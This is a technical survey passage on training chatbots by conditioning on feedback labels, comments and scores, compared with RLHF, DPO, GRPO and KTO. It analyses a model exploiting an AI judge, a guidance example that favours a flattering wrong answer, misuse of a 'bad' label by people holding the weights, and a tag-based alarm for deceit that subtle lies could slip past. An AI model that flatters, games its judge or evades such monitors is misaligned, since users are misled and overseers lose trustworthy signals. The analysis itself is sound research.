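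In the dialogue test, Liu and colleagues took existing conversations and replaced each chatbot reply with one from the model under test. The human messages therefore stayed the same, even when the model's reply would have confused or annoyed a real user.

Most of the benefit seems to come from seeing two answers together, and little from the longer phrases. In one test on summaries, the researchers removed the descriptive templates and kept only the good/bad verdicts. This version still beat RLHF, by 42.4% to 32.1%. When people compared it with the full method, they called 74.3% of the pairs a tie, preferred the full method in 15.1% and the simpler version in 10.6%.

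On summaries, Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than the supervised baselines with small models but overtook them as the models grew, as one would expect if it relies on a model's ability to compare two passages. It also makes the training texts longer, so training takes more compute. And it needs two answers to the same prompt, while a log of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings usually has only one.

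Better training data can matter as much as a better method. Liu and colleagues compared their Chain of Hindsight model with Koala, a chatbot fine-tuned without labels on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Human raters judged the two about equal, but a model trained on the same comparison data as Chain of Hindsight with ordinary approval labels did much worse than Koala. Combining Chain of Hindsight with Koala's data produced a better chatbot than Koala.

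### Phrases in place of tokens

Chain of Hindsight changed the layout of the training text as well as the wording of the label. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) tested the wording more directly. Its method, ALT, follows Quark's loop but replaces the quantile tokens with phrases. In the toxicity task, the five levels became "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic".

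With GPT-2 as the base model, 1.8% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 with Quark, compared with 0.4% with ALT. The text was about equally fluent. Both methods divided the scores into five levels, so ALT's phrases can't have carried more information about each response than Quark's tokens did. This suggests that the gain came from the model's existing knowledge of what "nontoxic" means. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Abadal Lloret and colleagues tested a Quark model trained by Quark's developers.

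They repeated the comparison on summaries of Reddit posts, this time training both versions themselves. GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to PPO's in 50% of comparisons and Quark's to PPO's in 36%. ALT used 19,000 training prompts, compared with PPO's 116,000. ALT's summaries were about a third shorter than PPO's, which probably lowered ALT's win rate, since Dong and colleagues had warned that GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers.

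Neither method worked on summaries until the researchers changed how they assigned the labels. Quark had ranked all responses to all prompts together. The researchers instead generated 96 summaries of each post and ranked them against one another, which they describe as crucial. A post that is hard to summarise gets low scores whatever the model writes, so a label based on ranking all summaries together partly reflects how hard the post is. Ranking within each post removes that effect.

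#### The dialogue experiment

For dialogue, ALT started from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model already trained with SFT on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. In each of 20 rounds, the model generated 20 responses to each of 2,048 prompts. GPT-3.5 then gave each response one of four labels: "Harmless and very helpful", "Harmless and helpful", "Harmless and not helpful" or "Harmful". The model trained on up to two responses from each category per prompt, which kept the common categories from crowding out the rare ones. In later rounds, it generated its responses with the "Harmless and very helpful" label in the input.

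GPT-3.5 also graded the results. The number of responses it rated harmless and very helpful rose by 49%, and the number it rated harmful fell by 50%. ALT produced fewer harmful responses than the same model trained with DPO and came close to it overall. But the DPO model tended to ramble. More than 70% of its responses hit the 256-token limit, compared with about 10% for ALT, whose training excluded responses that hit the limit.

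The researchers also built a numeric version of the method, modelled on SteerLM, in which the same GPT-3.5 judgements were written as strings such as "harmful:0,helpful:2". This version produced no more responses in either of the two helpful categories than the original SFT model. It became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, for instance by refusing to answer or giving unrelated replies. Its text also drifted much further from the SFT model's.

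This is good evidence that wording can matter, since both versions received the same information. It is weaker evidence against SteerLM, because SteerLM used human ratings, a trained label predictor and a single long run on existing conversations. The gap is surprisingly large, given that "helpful:2" contains a word the model would have seen in pretraining. A larger model might do better with the numeric format.

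The way GPT-3.5 assigned labels also shaped the results. In one published example, a user asks what to put in a sister's shampoo bottle as a prank. ALT replies that it is sorry to hear this, that the user seems to be in a difficult situation, and that it would like to know more. The numeric version says several times that the sister is not a living person. ALT's answer is better but still useless. The instructions to GPT-3.5 included an example in which a request for more detail received the top label, so ALT may have learned to respond this way because GPT-3.5 rated such replies highly. No people rated the dialogue, so the experiment can't show how often GPT-3.5 gave its top label to answers like this one.

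#### When the judge writes freely

ALT did not improve the model when GPT-3.5 wrote its own comments. GPT-3.5 assessed each summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence in a sentence of up to ten words. After six rounds, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the original model's in 51% of comparisons, and to PPO's in only 33%.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues blame unreliable feedback, since GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary. The published comments are also much alike. Many of the favourable ones are rearrangements of the words "accurate", "concise" and "coverage", and many of the others are about a lack of depth. Such comments can take far more forms than a four-way label, but they may hold little more information about the summary.

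### Free-form comments from a better judge

Luo and colleagues had more success with free-form comments a year later. Their model, which they call a feedback-conditional policy, takes a comment between two special markers, followed by the question, and learns to predict the response that received the comment.

The experiments started with Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. For mathematics, the model wrote eight answers to each problem in a large collection. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, gave feedback in place of people. For each answer, it wrote a casual comment in the style of a user and a more careful one in the style of a professional reviewer, and it gave a numeric score.

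In the first of two training stages, the model learned from a fixed set of answers and comments. In the second, it received each problem with a favourable comment and wrote four answers. Each answer then got a new comment, which replaced the favourable one when the model trained on that answer. For example, if the model was asked for a "correct and clear" answer but wrote a muddled one, it trained on that answer with a comment calling it muddled. SteerLM's resampling step does the same with scores.

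The main alternative was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GPT-5-nano provided the numeric scores. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics tests and three general reasoning tests.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
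|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Comments, fixed data | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| Comments, with online rounds | 38.7 | 47.8 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement in mathematics from conditioning on comments came from the online rounds, which added 9.9 points. With those rounds, the method matched GRPO, scoring higher on three of the five mathematics tests and lower on two. If comments held much more useful information than scores, the method would probably have beaten GRPO more clearly. But mathematics may be a poor test of this, because what matters most is whether the answer is right, and a score can record that.

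Luo and colleagues say the method works without verifiers or data filtering, but this is only partly true of the first stage. They discarded every problem on which the eight answers were all right or all wrong, then kept one right and one wrong answer for each remaining problem. This requires knowing which answers are correct, so a developer with a log of open-ended conversations usually couldn't do the same.

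The format of the training text mattered a great deal. Critique fine-tuning, a related method that trains a model to read an answer and then write the comment, lowered mathematics accuracy to 9.1% with the same kind of comments. When the comment is in the input instead, the model practises writing answers, which is what the tests measure.

#### Casual comments

Real users rarely write like professional reviewers, so Luo and colleagues tested the casual comments alone. In their default setup, which was simpler than the one behind the main results, accuracy fell from 35.3% with reviewer-style comments to 32.8% with user-style ones, still 5.8 points above the base. The 2.5-point drop is about as large as the effect of a routine training choice such as halving the batch size, which raised accuracy by 2.4 points.

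The result probably understates the difficulty of using real comments. GPT-5-nano wrote the casual comment and the careful review in the same reply, so both came from a judge with some ability to check the mathematics. A student who asks a chatbot for help with a problem may not know whether the answer is right. Luo and colleagues state that their method needs comments that aren't deceptive. If users praise wrong answers as correct, the model will learn to associate wrong answers with that praise. Tayal and colleagues similarly warn that models trained this way may learn to follow a critique even when it is mistaken.

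#### Shrinking answers

Many favourable comments praised answers for being concise, and this made the online rounds unstable. When the model received a comment containing the word "concise", it wrote a short answer. GPT-5-nano called the answer concise, and training on it made short answers more likely in the next round. Average length kept falling and the training loss became erratic.

Luo and colleagues fixed this by removing comments about length from the feedback they gave the model. Answers then grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO, and training became more stable. The fix works when a developer knows which word is causing the problem. Length is easy to measure, but the same loop could reinforce a quality that is harder to measure, such as warmth or confidence, and developers might not notice for several rounds.

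The GRPO model's scores from the judge, GPT-5-nano, kept rising after its accuracy had levelled off, while the comment-trained model's scores stayed lower at about the same accuracy. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their model avoided exploiting the judge. GRPO seems to have learned something that raised its scores without making its answers more accurate, but the experiment doesn't show that this made its answers worse.

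The study shows that conditioning on free-form comments can work with a capable judge and repeated rounds, which experience with GPT-3.5 had left in doubt. It didn't test dialogue, however.

#### Comments on the previous attempt

Comments can also be added to reinforcement learning. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called DITTO to imitate people, for example by playing a character or acting as a chatbot's user. DITTO writes a first attempt, and a language model scores and criticises it. DITTO then writes a second attempt with the criticism in its input. GRPO trains on both attempts, and it treats the second as though DITTO had written it without seeing the criticism. This teaches DITTO to do well on its first attempt, so it needs no comments after training.

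In DITTO, the comment describes the answer the model has just written and how to improve it, rather than the answer it is about to write, as in Luo and colleagues' method. On ten tests of imitating people or reasoning about what they think, the base model averaged 0.533, ordinary GRPO 0.678 and DITTO 0.726. DITTO beat GRPO on eight of the ten. The comments therefore seem to have helped more than scores alone did. But most of the improvement over the base model came from GRPO, and a language model again wrote the comments.

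### Asking for at least a given score

Developers can also use a sentence to ask for a minimum score, as Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) do in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*. Their method is meant for fixed data in which every response has a score. The input includes an instruction such as "Generate a response with a non-toxicity score greater than 0.80", and a second sentence gives the scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

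They wanted to solve an averaging problem. A model that perfectly learns a label covering a range of scores will only match the average of the training responses in that range, at least on the same prompts. Li and colleagues give a bound on how far an imperfect model can stray from that average:

$$|J-\bar r|\;\le\;(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\sqrt{\epsilon/2}.$$

Here $J$ is the model's expected score, $\bar r$ is the average score of the examples with that label, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible scores, and $\epsilon$ is the average KL divergence between the examples' distribution and the model's. With scores from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ = 0.02, the model's average must lie within 0.1 of the examples' average. Better training brings the two averages closer, even if the developer wants the model to score higher than its examples.

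#### Relabelling

Li and colleagues sort the responses into five equal levels and use the bottom of each level as a threshold. A response counts as a success for every threshold it reaches, so one in the top fifth can appear in the training data several times, each time with a different minimum in the instruction. Earlier work based on Schmidhuber's upside-down reinforcement learning had used similar instructions.

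They then remove the thresholds below the median, which matters a great deal. Suppose there are 100 responses, 20 at each level. With all five thresholds, these responses produce 300 training examples, but only 20 carry the highest threshold, which is the one the developer will use later. Keeping only the two thresholds above the median leaves 60 examples, and 20 of them, or a third, carry the highest threshold. The bottom 60 responses drop out of training.

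For the highest threshold, the examples are the same 20 responses that would carry the top label in the ordinary method. A perfect learner would therefore produce the same distribution with either method, and the averaging problem would remain. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect the model to benefit by generalising from several thresholds how responses change as the minimum rises.

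#### Results

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. In the toxicity task, the model trained on its own responses to 85,000 prompts, with scores from Google's Perspective API. In the programming task, it trained on 20,000 solutions scored for how efficiently they ran. The table shows the average toxicity of the most toxic of five responses (lower is better), the share of programs that passed their tests, and an efficiency score from 0 to 1.

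| Training | Toxicity | Programs passed | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning on the top 25% | 0.139 | 72.3% | 0.563 |
| Relabelled data with the instructions removed | 0.132 | 72.7% | 0.598 |
| Score range, as a token | 0.134 | 71.8% | 0.650 |
| Score range, in words | 0.129 | 73.1% | 0.662 |
| Minimum score, as a token | 0.125 | 76.4% | 0.676 |
| Minimum score, in words | 0.115 | 77.7% | 0.714 |
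| Quark | 0.107 | 81.3% | 0.730 |
| PPO | 0.102 | 82.6% | 0.719 |

Putting the labels into words helped with both kinds of label, and it helped more with minimum scores than with ranges. Repeating good responses explains only part of the gain, since the same data without the instructions gave clearly worse results (second row). The full method also beat the other fixed-data methods on both tasks when the researchers switched to Llama 3.1 8B, though its advantage on toxicity was smaller.

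Removing the low thresholds was essential. With all of them left in, toxicity for minimum scores written in words rose from 0.115 to 0.156, worse than with filtered fine-tuning. This complicates the case for keeping bad examples, because the best version of the method discards more than half the data, much as filtering does, and gains its advantage from how it labels the rest.

More precise labels didn't help either. When the researchers wrote each response's exact score to two decimal places, toxicity was 0.168, compared with 0.129 for ranges described in words, and programs were much less efficient. Each exact score had few examples, and the model evidently didn't make up for this by treating 0.83 and 0.84 as nearly the same. What it learned about language seems to help more with words than with small differences between numbers.

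Quark and PPO still did better on every measure in the table, since they could generate new responses and learn from their scores. They also took longer to train. On the programming task, PPO needed 24.5 hours and Quark 20.8, compared with 12.4 for the new method, because every new program had to run before it could be scored.

None of the three tasks was a conversation, but the last one used ratings from real people. The model, trained on shoppers' one-to-five-star ratings, read a shopper's past music purchases and recommended another item. The measure was how high well-liked items ranked in the model's top ten. A model asked in words for a minimum rating scored 1.15%, and one asked in words for a particular rating scored 0.74%. Both scores are very low, so neither model was good at predicting what people would buy.

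The data did resemble a chatbot's log in that each example had a single rating and no alternative to compare it with. To use a DPO-based method, the researchers had to treat other items as rejected by the shopper, who might never have seen them. That method did worse than filtered fine-tuning. A developer whose users rate one answer at a time has the same problem with DPO, and conditioning on the rating avoids it.

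## Choosing the label at generation time

During training, a response's label depends on the response. Once the chatbot is in use, someone has to choose the label before the response is generated, and that choice can greatly change the response.

### How much the setting matters

Luo and colleagues tested their comment-trained model on MATH500, a set of maths problems, with one of four comments in the input each time. They gave the same comments to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chatbot built on the same base model, and told it to expect the given comment on its answer.

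| Comment in the input | Accuracy | Answers containing code | Ordinary chatbot's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely favourable | 68.5% | 22.7% | 76.2% |
| Entirely unfavourable | 17.1% | 55.6% | 77.4% |
| Correct but wordy | 61.1% | 46.3% | 77.5% |
| Correct, with unnecessary code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 76.6% |

The base model scored 63.8%, so the favourable comment raised accuracy by 4.7 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 46.7. If the judge is accurate, only correct answers receive praise for being correct, so a model that had learned the data perfectly would nearly always be right when given that praise. The real model still has to solve the problem, which is much harder than giving a wrong answer on request. The last two comments also describe a correct answer, yet accuracy with them was lower than the base model's.

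Luo and colleagues conclude that training on bad answers doesn't hurt the model's performance when it receives a favourable comment. Filtered fine-tuning scored only slightly higher on the same problems, at 69.2%, which supports this. They attribute the ordinary chatbot's steady accuracy to training on good answers alone. A simpler explanation is that nobody had trained it to treat an expected critique as a request.

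SteerLM's toxicity setting had a smaller effect. Dong and colleagues took the opening messages of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour, and used Google's Perspective API to score the toxicity of SteerLM's replies from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.063 with toxicity set to 0, 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9. ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 0.066. Each higher setting raised the average, with more than half of the total increase between 0 and 3, but even the highest setting produced mostly mild text.

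SteerLM's humour changed in steps as its humour setting rose. When Dong and colleagues asked for a joke, it told one at 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. Asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at settings from 0 to 3. At 6 it added a quip about brushing your teeth, and at 9 it replied, "By spending it with you, of course!" For their benchmark tests, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0. A public chatbot with those settings would apparently refuse to tell jokes, so a default that works for most requests can be wrong for some.

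### Asking for more than the data contain

A developer who uses numeric scores instead of a "good" token can ask for a score higher than any in training. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, a forum post introducing software for this kind of training, raises the question of whether a model would do better if asked for a reward of 2 when the highest in training was 1, but reports no results. The software uses a linear function to convert the score into part of the network's input, so a 2 shifts that input in the same direction as a 1, but further.

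*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts scores from several reward models into the prompt. The scores of the model's responses rose with the scores requested, and the researchers saw potential for going beyond the training range. However, under their rules for choosing a request, the requested scores never exceed the highest in the data. Li and colleagues' results are also discouraging, because their model did poorly with exact scores even inside the training range. In one Atari game, Decision Transformer sometimes beat every run in its training data, but game scores are much less noisy than conversation ratings.

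Requesting a high score that many training examples have is safer than requesting an extreme one. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) did this in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, using a language model that writes chemical formulas to match a list of properties. When more of a property was always better, they requested its 90th percentile in the training data.

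This caution can lead to lower scores. In one test, the goal was a molecule that was both heavy and suitable as a drug. On a scale where 0 is the unconditioned model's average and 1 is the value of the requested properties, conditioning scored 0.70 and reinforcement learning scored 2.84. On several such goals, reinforcement learning scored high by producing valid molecules very unlike those in the data. Peysakhovich and Berman weren't sure whether to count this as success or as exploiting the scoring formula.

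The case for conditioning a chatbot on an ordinary high score, rather than a very high one, is still mostly theoretical. Very high scores are more likely to be inflated by a generous rater or a predictor's mistake, and fewer training examples have them.

### Scores that rarely go together

Each score in a request can be common while the combination is rare. Suppose 10% of 10,000 responses get the top score for helpfulness and 10% get the top score for harmlessness. If the two are independent, 100 responses have both. If the most helpful responses tend to be less harmless, there might be only 10. The model would then have very few examples of the combination to learn from, and the 1/q limit on how much more likely an answer can become would rise to 1,000.

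Yang and colleagues found this kind of shortage in HH-RLHF, where most responses had middling scores and few came close to the best available combinations of two rewards. So they had the model generate more responses, usually requesting the maximum for every score but one. They discarded those that fell below a threshold on every score and trained on the rest.

They also worked out how to turn a user's priorities into a request. With $N$ attributes, any attribute given at least $1/N$ of the total weight gets its maximum score, and the others get proportionally less. If a user gives helpfulness 70% of the weight and harmlessness 30%, the request is for maximum helpfulness and a harmlessness score 60% of the way up its range. With equal weights, the request is for the maximum of both, the combination that was scarcest in the original data.

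Peysakhovich and Berman tested such requests on 24 formulas for trading off chemical properties, each time asking the model for the combination that would score highest. The requests worked well on average, with a mean of 0.73 on the scale above, but on four formulas they did worse than both reinforcement learning and the guidance method described below. Those four formulas called for one property to be high and another low, although the two usually rise together. In the worst case the model scored −0.14, which is worse than making no request at all.

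Peysakhovich and Berman chose molecules partly because they saw few such conflicts in chatbot data. In SteerLM's data, for example, helpfulness and humour are mostly independent. Yang and colleagues' experience suggests the best combinations can still be scarce.

### Guidance between the two labels

A developer can push beyond the "good" label without inventing a new one by using the difference between the model's good and bad settings. The technique, classifier-free guidance, came from image generators, which often steer away from a negative prompt such as "bad quality, deformed". For a chatbot, the software runs the model twice at each step, once with each label, and calculates

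$$\log p_w(y_t)=\log p(y_t\mid\text{good})+w\big[\log p(y_t\mid\text{good})-\log p(y_t\mid\text{bad})\big]+\text{constant}.$$

Every term also depends on the conversation and the tokens so far, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $w=0$, this is ordinary conditioning on "good". With $w=2$, a token that is twice as likely after "good" as after "bad" gets four times the weight it has with $w=0$, before normalization.

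The effect is easiest to see for whole answers. By Bayes' rule, for an answer with approval rate $a(y)$,

$$\frac{p(y\mid\text{good})}{p(y\mid\text{bad})}=\frac{a(y)}{1-a(y)}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The second fraction is the same for every answer, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled. The guided distribution is therefore

$$p_w(y)\;\propto\;p_0(y)\,a(y)\left(\frac{a(y)}{1-a(y)}\right)^{w}.$$

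Guidance multiplies the conditioned distribution by the odds of approval raised to the power $w$. The resulting distribution is also the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning with β = 1 when the reward is $\log a$ plus $w$ times the log odds of approval. In the earlier example, the blunt, clear and flattering answers have approval rates of 20%, 50% and 90%, so their odds are 0.25, 1 and 9.

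| Guidance weight $w$ | Blunt, correct | Clear, correct | Flattering, wrong | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

A weight of 1 favours flattery more strongly than four exact rounds of retraining would. With a weight of 2, the chatbot gives the wrong answer more often than the RLHF model with β = 0.1 did.

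Guidance also removes the 1/q limit. An answer with 99% approval has odds of 99, and one with 99.9% has odds of 999, so when $w=1$ a difference of 0.9 percentage points in approval becomes about a tenfold difference in weight. If some answers in the log had never received a thumbs down, an exact calculation would produce only those answers, even if each had appeared only once.

A developer can get a milder effect by replacing the "bad" label with no label. The guided distribution is then proportional to $p_0(y)\,a(y)^{1+w}$, which is the result of $1+w$ exact rounds of retraining. With $w=1$, the flattering answer appears 45% of the time instead of 82%. This requires training the model on some unlabelled examples. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) drops the label at random 10% of the time. The paper applies guidance to agents' actions and notes that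 a developer can adjust the weight at test time, whereas changing comparable settings in reinforcement learning requires retraining.

These formulas describe complete answers, but the software applies guidance one token at a time. At each step, the relevant odds are that the answer will be approved if the model adds a given token and then finishes without guidance. Peysakhovich and Berman therefore treat guidance as an approximation to one step of improvement in reinforcement learning. They note that the approximation is better for a two-way label than for many attributes.

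### Guidance in practice

The best evidence from a chatbot concerns style. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT4All, a small open chatbot, and contrasted its default instructions with edited ones that asked, for example, for a sad response. People then compared guided and unguided answers. At the best setting, equivalent to $w=2$, they judged that the guided answer followed the edited instructions better in 75% of comparisons. Guided answers were still as relevant to the user's question at that setting, but became less relevant from $w=3$ upwards. The study collected 611 votes across six strengths, or about 100 for each, so it is uncertain which strength works best.

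Guidance had to be much weaker for programming. Sanchez and colleagues contrasted the task description with almost no prompt. Their smallest model solved 11.0% of problems on the first try without guidance, 11.8% with $w=0.1$ and 8.6% with $w=1$. With 100 tries, it solved 22.0% without guidance but only 17.6% with $w=1$, because guidance made its attempts less varied.

Neither experiment used approval labels, and answers written under different approval labels may differ in more ways than the developer intends. Luo and colleagues' model wrote answers more than twice as long under the unfavourable comment as under the favourable one, and included code more than twice as often. Guidance away from the unfavourable comment and towards the favourable one would therefore push towards short answers without code, whether or not that helped.

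Very unlikely tokens cause another problem. Suppose a token has a probability of 1 in 10,000 after "good" and 1 in 1,000,000 after "bad". With $w=2$, guidance multiplies its weight by 10,000, enough to compete with the most likely tokens, but the model has seen too few examples to estimate either probability well. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore blocks any token that is very unlikely under the ordinary prompt. With this change, guidance no longer follows Bayes' rule exactly, but it worked well in the paper's tests. Peysakhovich and Berman similarly allow only tokens from the most likely 95% of the unguided distribution.

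With that restriction, the guided model scored 0.56 on average across the 24 chemical formulas. Reinforcement learning scored 0.41 after 500 training steps, 0.59 after 1,000 and 0.76 after 2,000. Guidance achieved a good part of the gain without retraining for each formula, but the best version ran the model 64 times per token, each time with a different set of properties, whereas a two-way label needs only two runs per token.

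Even so, *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that deployed language models rarely use guidance. One reason is probably that guidance doubles the computation for every answer. Peysakhovich and Berman avoided the extra computation at generation time by training the model for 50 steps to imitate its own guided output. Reinforcement learning progressed much faster from that starting point, but training the model to imitate for longer eventually made it diverge.

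### Access to the bad label

Guidance against the bad label requires a model that can still produce bad answers on request. Dong and colleagues mention legitimate uses for this ability, such as writing a hostile character's lines in a game, but acknowledge that malicious users could ask for toxic or violent text. They suggest letting users control only some attributes by default and requiring an acceptable reason to control the others.

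A company can enforce such a rule when the model runs on its own servers, because its software assembles the input. The company can reserve a special token for its own use and remove any copy that a user types. Labels in ordinary words are harder to protect, since a user can write "toxic" or a close synonym anywhere in the conversation.

Anyone who has the model's weights can choose any label. A developer could take two untested precautions before releasing the weights. The first is to delete the bad token and its vector, but the rest of the network would still contain what it had learned about bad text. Someone with examples of such text could train a replacement vector by adjusting perhaps a few thousand numbers. The second is to block the token's effect on the network's internal activity, but a user with the weights could remove the block or fine-tune the model to get around it.

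The danger also depends on what the label covers. Korbak and colleagues' bad token mostly marked harmless sentences, so a label reserved for the worst 1% would help a malicious user produce harmful text more effectively. Deleting the bad label wouldn't make the model safe, however, because attack prompts drew bad text even from models conditioned on "good".

### Dearnaley's proposal

In *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a forum post about Korbak's experiments, Roger Dearnaley suggests using the bad label as an alarm. Developers would put opening and closing tags around passages of pretraining text that show deceit, criminality, anger and many other kinds of behaviour. At each step of generation, the software would record the probability the model gave to each opening tag, then set it to zero so that the model couldn't start a tagged passage. A rise in the probability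 of the deceit tag would warn developers that something in the conversation, perhaps a user's attempt to get around the rules, was pushing the model towards deceit.

A developer could also make a tag less likely without banning it, and could change the setting during a conversation. A customer-service chatbot might end a conversation if the anger tag became too likely.

Dearnaley expects the labelling to be easier than catching an AI in a lie. The classifier only has to recognise lies already written by people who had no reason to adapt to the classifier. If developers trained a chatbot against a lie detector, the chatbot might learn to lie more subtly.

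However, banning a tag doesn't remove the examples that the classifier missed. Suppose 1% of sentences are deceitful and the classifier tags nine out of ten. About one in 1,000 untagged sentences is then deceitful, and a perfectly trained model will write deceitful sentences at that rate even with the tag banned. These are likely to be the subtler lies, which the alarm would also miss.

False alarms could also be common. If one answer in 1,000 is deceitful, and the alarm catches 95% of those but also goes off for 2% of honest answers, fewer than 5% of alarms will be real. Such an alarm could be used to select conversations for review, but it would be a poor reason to end one.

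A commenter objected that a model unable to write "bad" text couldn't warn anyone about a danger. Dearnaley replied that the tags should mark lies but not honest reports of other people's lies, so the classifier has to tell the two apart. Others worried that a bug or leaked weights could turn on the worst behaviour. Dearnaley agreed that releasing a model with a criminality tag would be unwise, and suggested training a second model to copy its behaviour with that setting permanently off, though this would make the copy worse at writing crime fiction.

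Dearnaley calls his proposal a research avenue, not a finished solution. He thinks it could work for AI up to roughly human level, but probably not for systems that can invent new kinds of bad behaviour. Maini and colleagues' tag-based search suggests that a tag's probability can be a useful signal. But their tag marked text whose harm is apparent from the wording, whereas a lie can be worded exactly like an honest statement.

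## Dialogue quality compared with RLHF and preference training

Conditioning is only worth using if people like its answers about as much as those from RLHF or DPO. A fair comparison requires training every method on the same judgements. Two studies did this with conversational data, one using good/bad labels and the other numerical scores, and came to different conclusions about conditioning.

### Four methods on the same preferences

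Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, combined three public sets of human preferences: HH-RLHF, Open Assistant and SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit. They trained seven open models: four from the Pythia family, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three from the Llama family, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. After SFT, each model went through one of four further methods:

- Conditional SFT is the basic algorithm with two labels. In each pair, the preferred answer gets a "good" token and the other gets a "bad" one.
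- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) trains the model until the preferred answer is more probable than the other by a set margin, and adds the ordinary SFT loss.
- DPO works as described earlier.
- Offline PPO applies PPO's loss to the existing answers, with a reward of +1 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other. It uses no reward model, and the chatbot writes no new answers.

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the dataset answers that had served as SFT targets, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

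DPO and offline PPO matched or beat the other two methods at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only on the two largest of the seven models, both Llamas with at least 13 billion parameters. On those two models, they won at least half of their comparisons with the dataset answers, which no other combination of method and model achieved. Up to 7 billion parameters, no method improved much on SFT alone, so those results can't show which method is best.

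Offline PPO is the most useful method to compare with conditional SFT because both used the same information, a good or bad label on each answer. Offline PPO's advantage on the larger models must therefore come from the loss or the training settings.

One possible reason is that, in theory, DPO pushes a modest majority among raters towards near certainty, while conditioning reproduces the raters' split. Suppose 100 pairs contain the same two answers, A and B, and raters preferred A in 60 of them. The good token then comes before A 60 times and before B 40 times, so a perfectly trained conditional model gives A 60% of the time. DPO's optimum instead raises the 60 to 40 odds to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, the value Ethayarajh and colleagues used, and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the odds become 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives A 98% of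 the time. Real training may stop well short of this.

The settings may also have put conditional SFT at a disadvantage. Unless they stated otherwise, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained every method with DPO's default learning rate, which is low, so each update moves the parameters only a little. They found that their new method usually worked best at 2 to 10 times DPO's best rate, but they describe no similar tuning for conditional SFT, which also has to learn what its two tokens mean.

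### KTO

The new method, KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, are less sensitive to changes further from that point, and usually feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

KTO can learn from the same log as an approval-conditioned model, with one thumbs up or down per response. It doesn't put the label in the input. The label instead decides whether training raises or lowers the response's probability. Let

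$$r=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

measure how much more probable response $y$ has become since the start of training, and let $z$ be the KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average of $r$ over the responses the chatbot now produces. The loss is

$$\lambda_{\text{good}}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z))\big]\quad\text{for a good response,}$$

$$\lambda_{\text{bad}}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z-r))\big]\quad\text{for a bad one.}$$

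The two $\lambda$ weights set how much each kind of example counts. To lower the loss on a good response, the model has to raise $r$ above the reference point $z$. If it does this crudely, by drifting far from the starting model, $z$ rises too and the loss doesn't fall. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the model to learn what makes a response good. Calculating $z$ exactly would require new samples, so they estimate it by matching each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt and averaging the change in probability.

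The updates are strongest when $r$ equals $z$ and weaken in both directions. With β = 0.1, a response has less than 3% of its original influence once $r-z$ reaches 50. In a 200-token response, this happens when each token has become about 28% more probable relative to the reference point. The influence is just as small at −50, when the model has become much less likely to produce a response labelled "good". KTO therefore largely ignores labels that conflict with the other examples. This reduces the effect of careless ratings, but KTO may also ignore good answers that are hard to learn.

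DPO keeps making large updates on such examples. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO a loss with the same shape as DPO's, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 53.5% to 42.5%.

KTO and conditioning favour similar answers. In the earlier log of 1,000 answers, 360 have a thumbs up and 640 a thumbs down. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing KTO's weights so that the good examples count for 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as the bad ones. If the totals are equal and $z$ stays fixed, KTO raises the probability of every answer with an approval rate above the 36% average and lowers the probability of the rest. Conditioning on "good" also makes exactly those answers more likely, but it multiplies each answer's probability by a fixed factor, its approval rate divided by the average. KTO has no such factor and keeps changing the probabilities until its loss flattens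 out.

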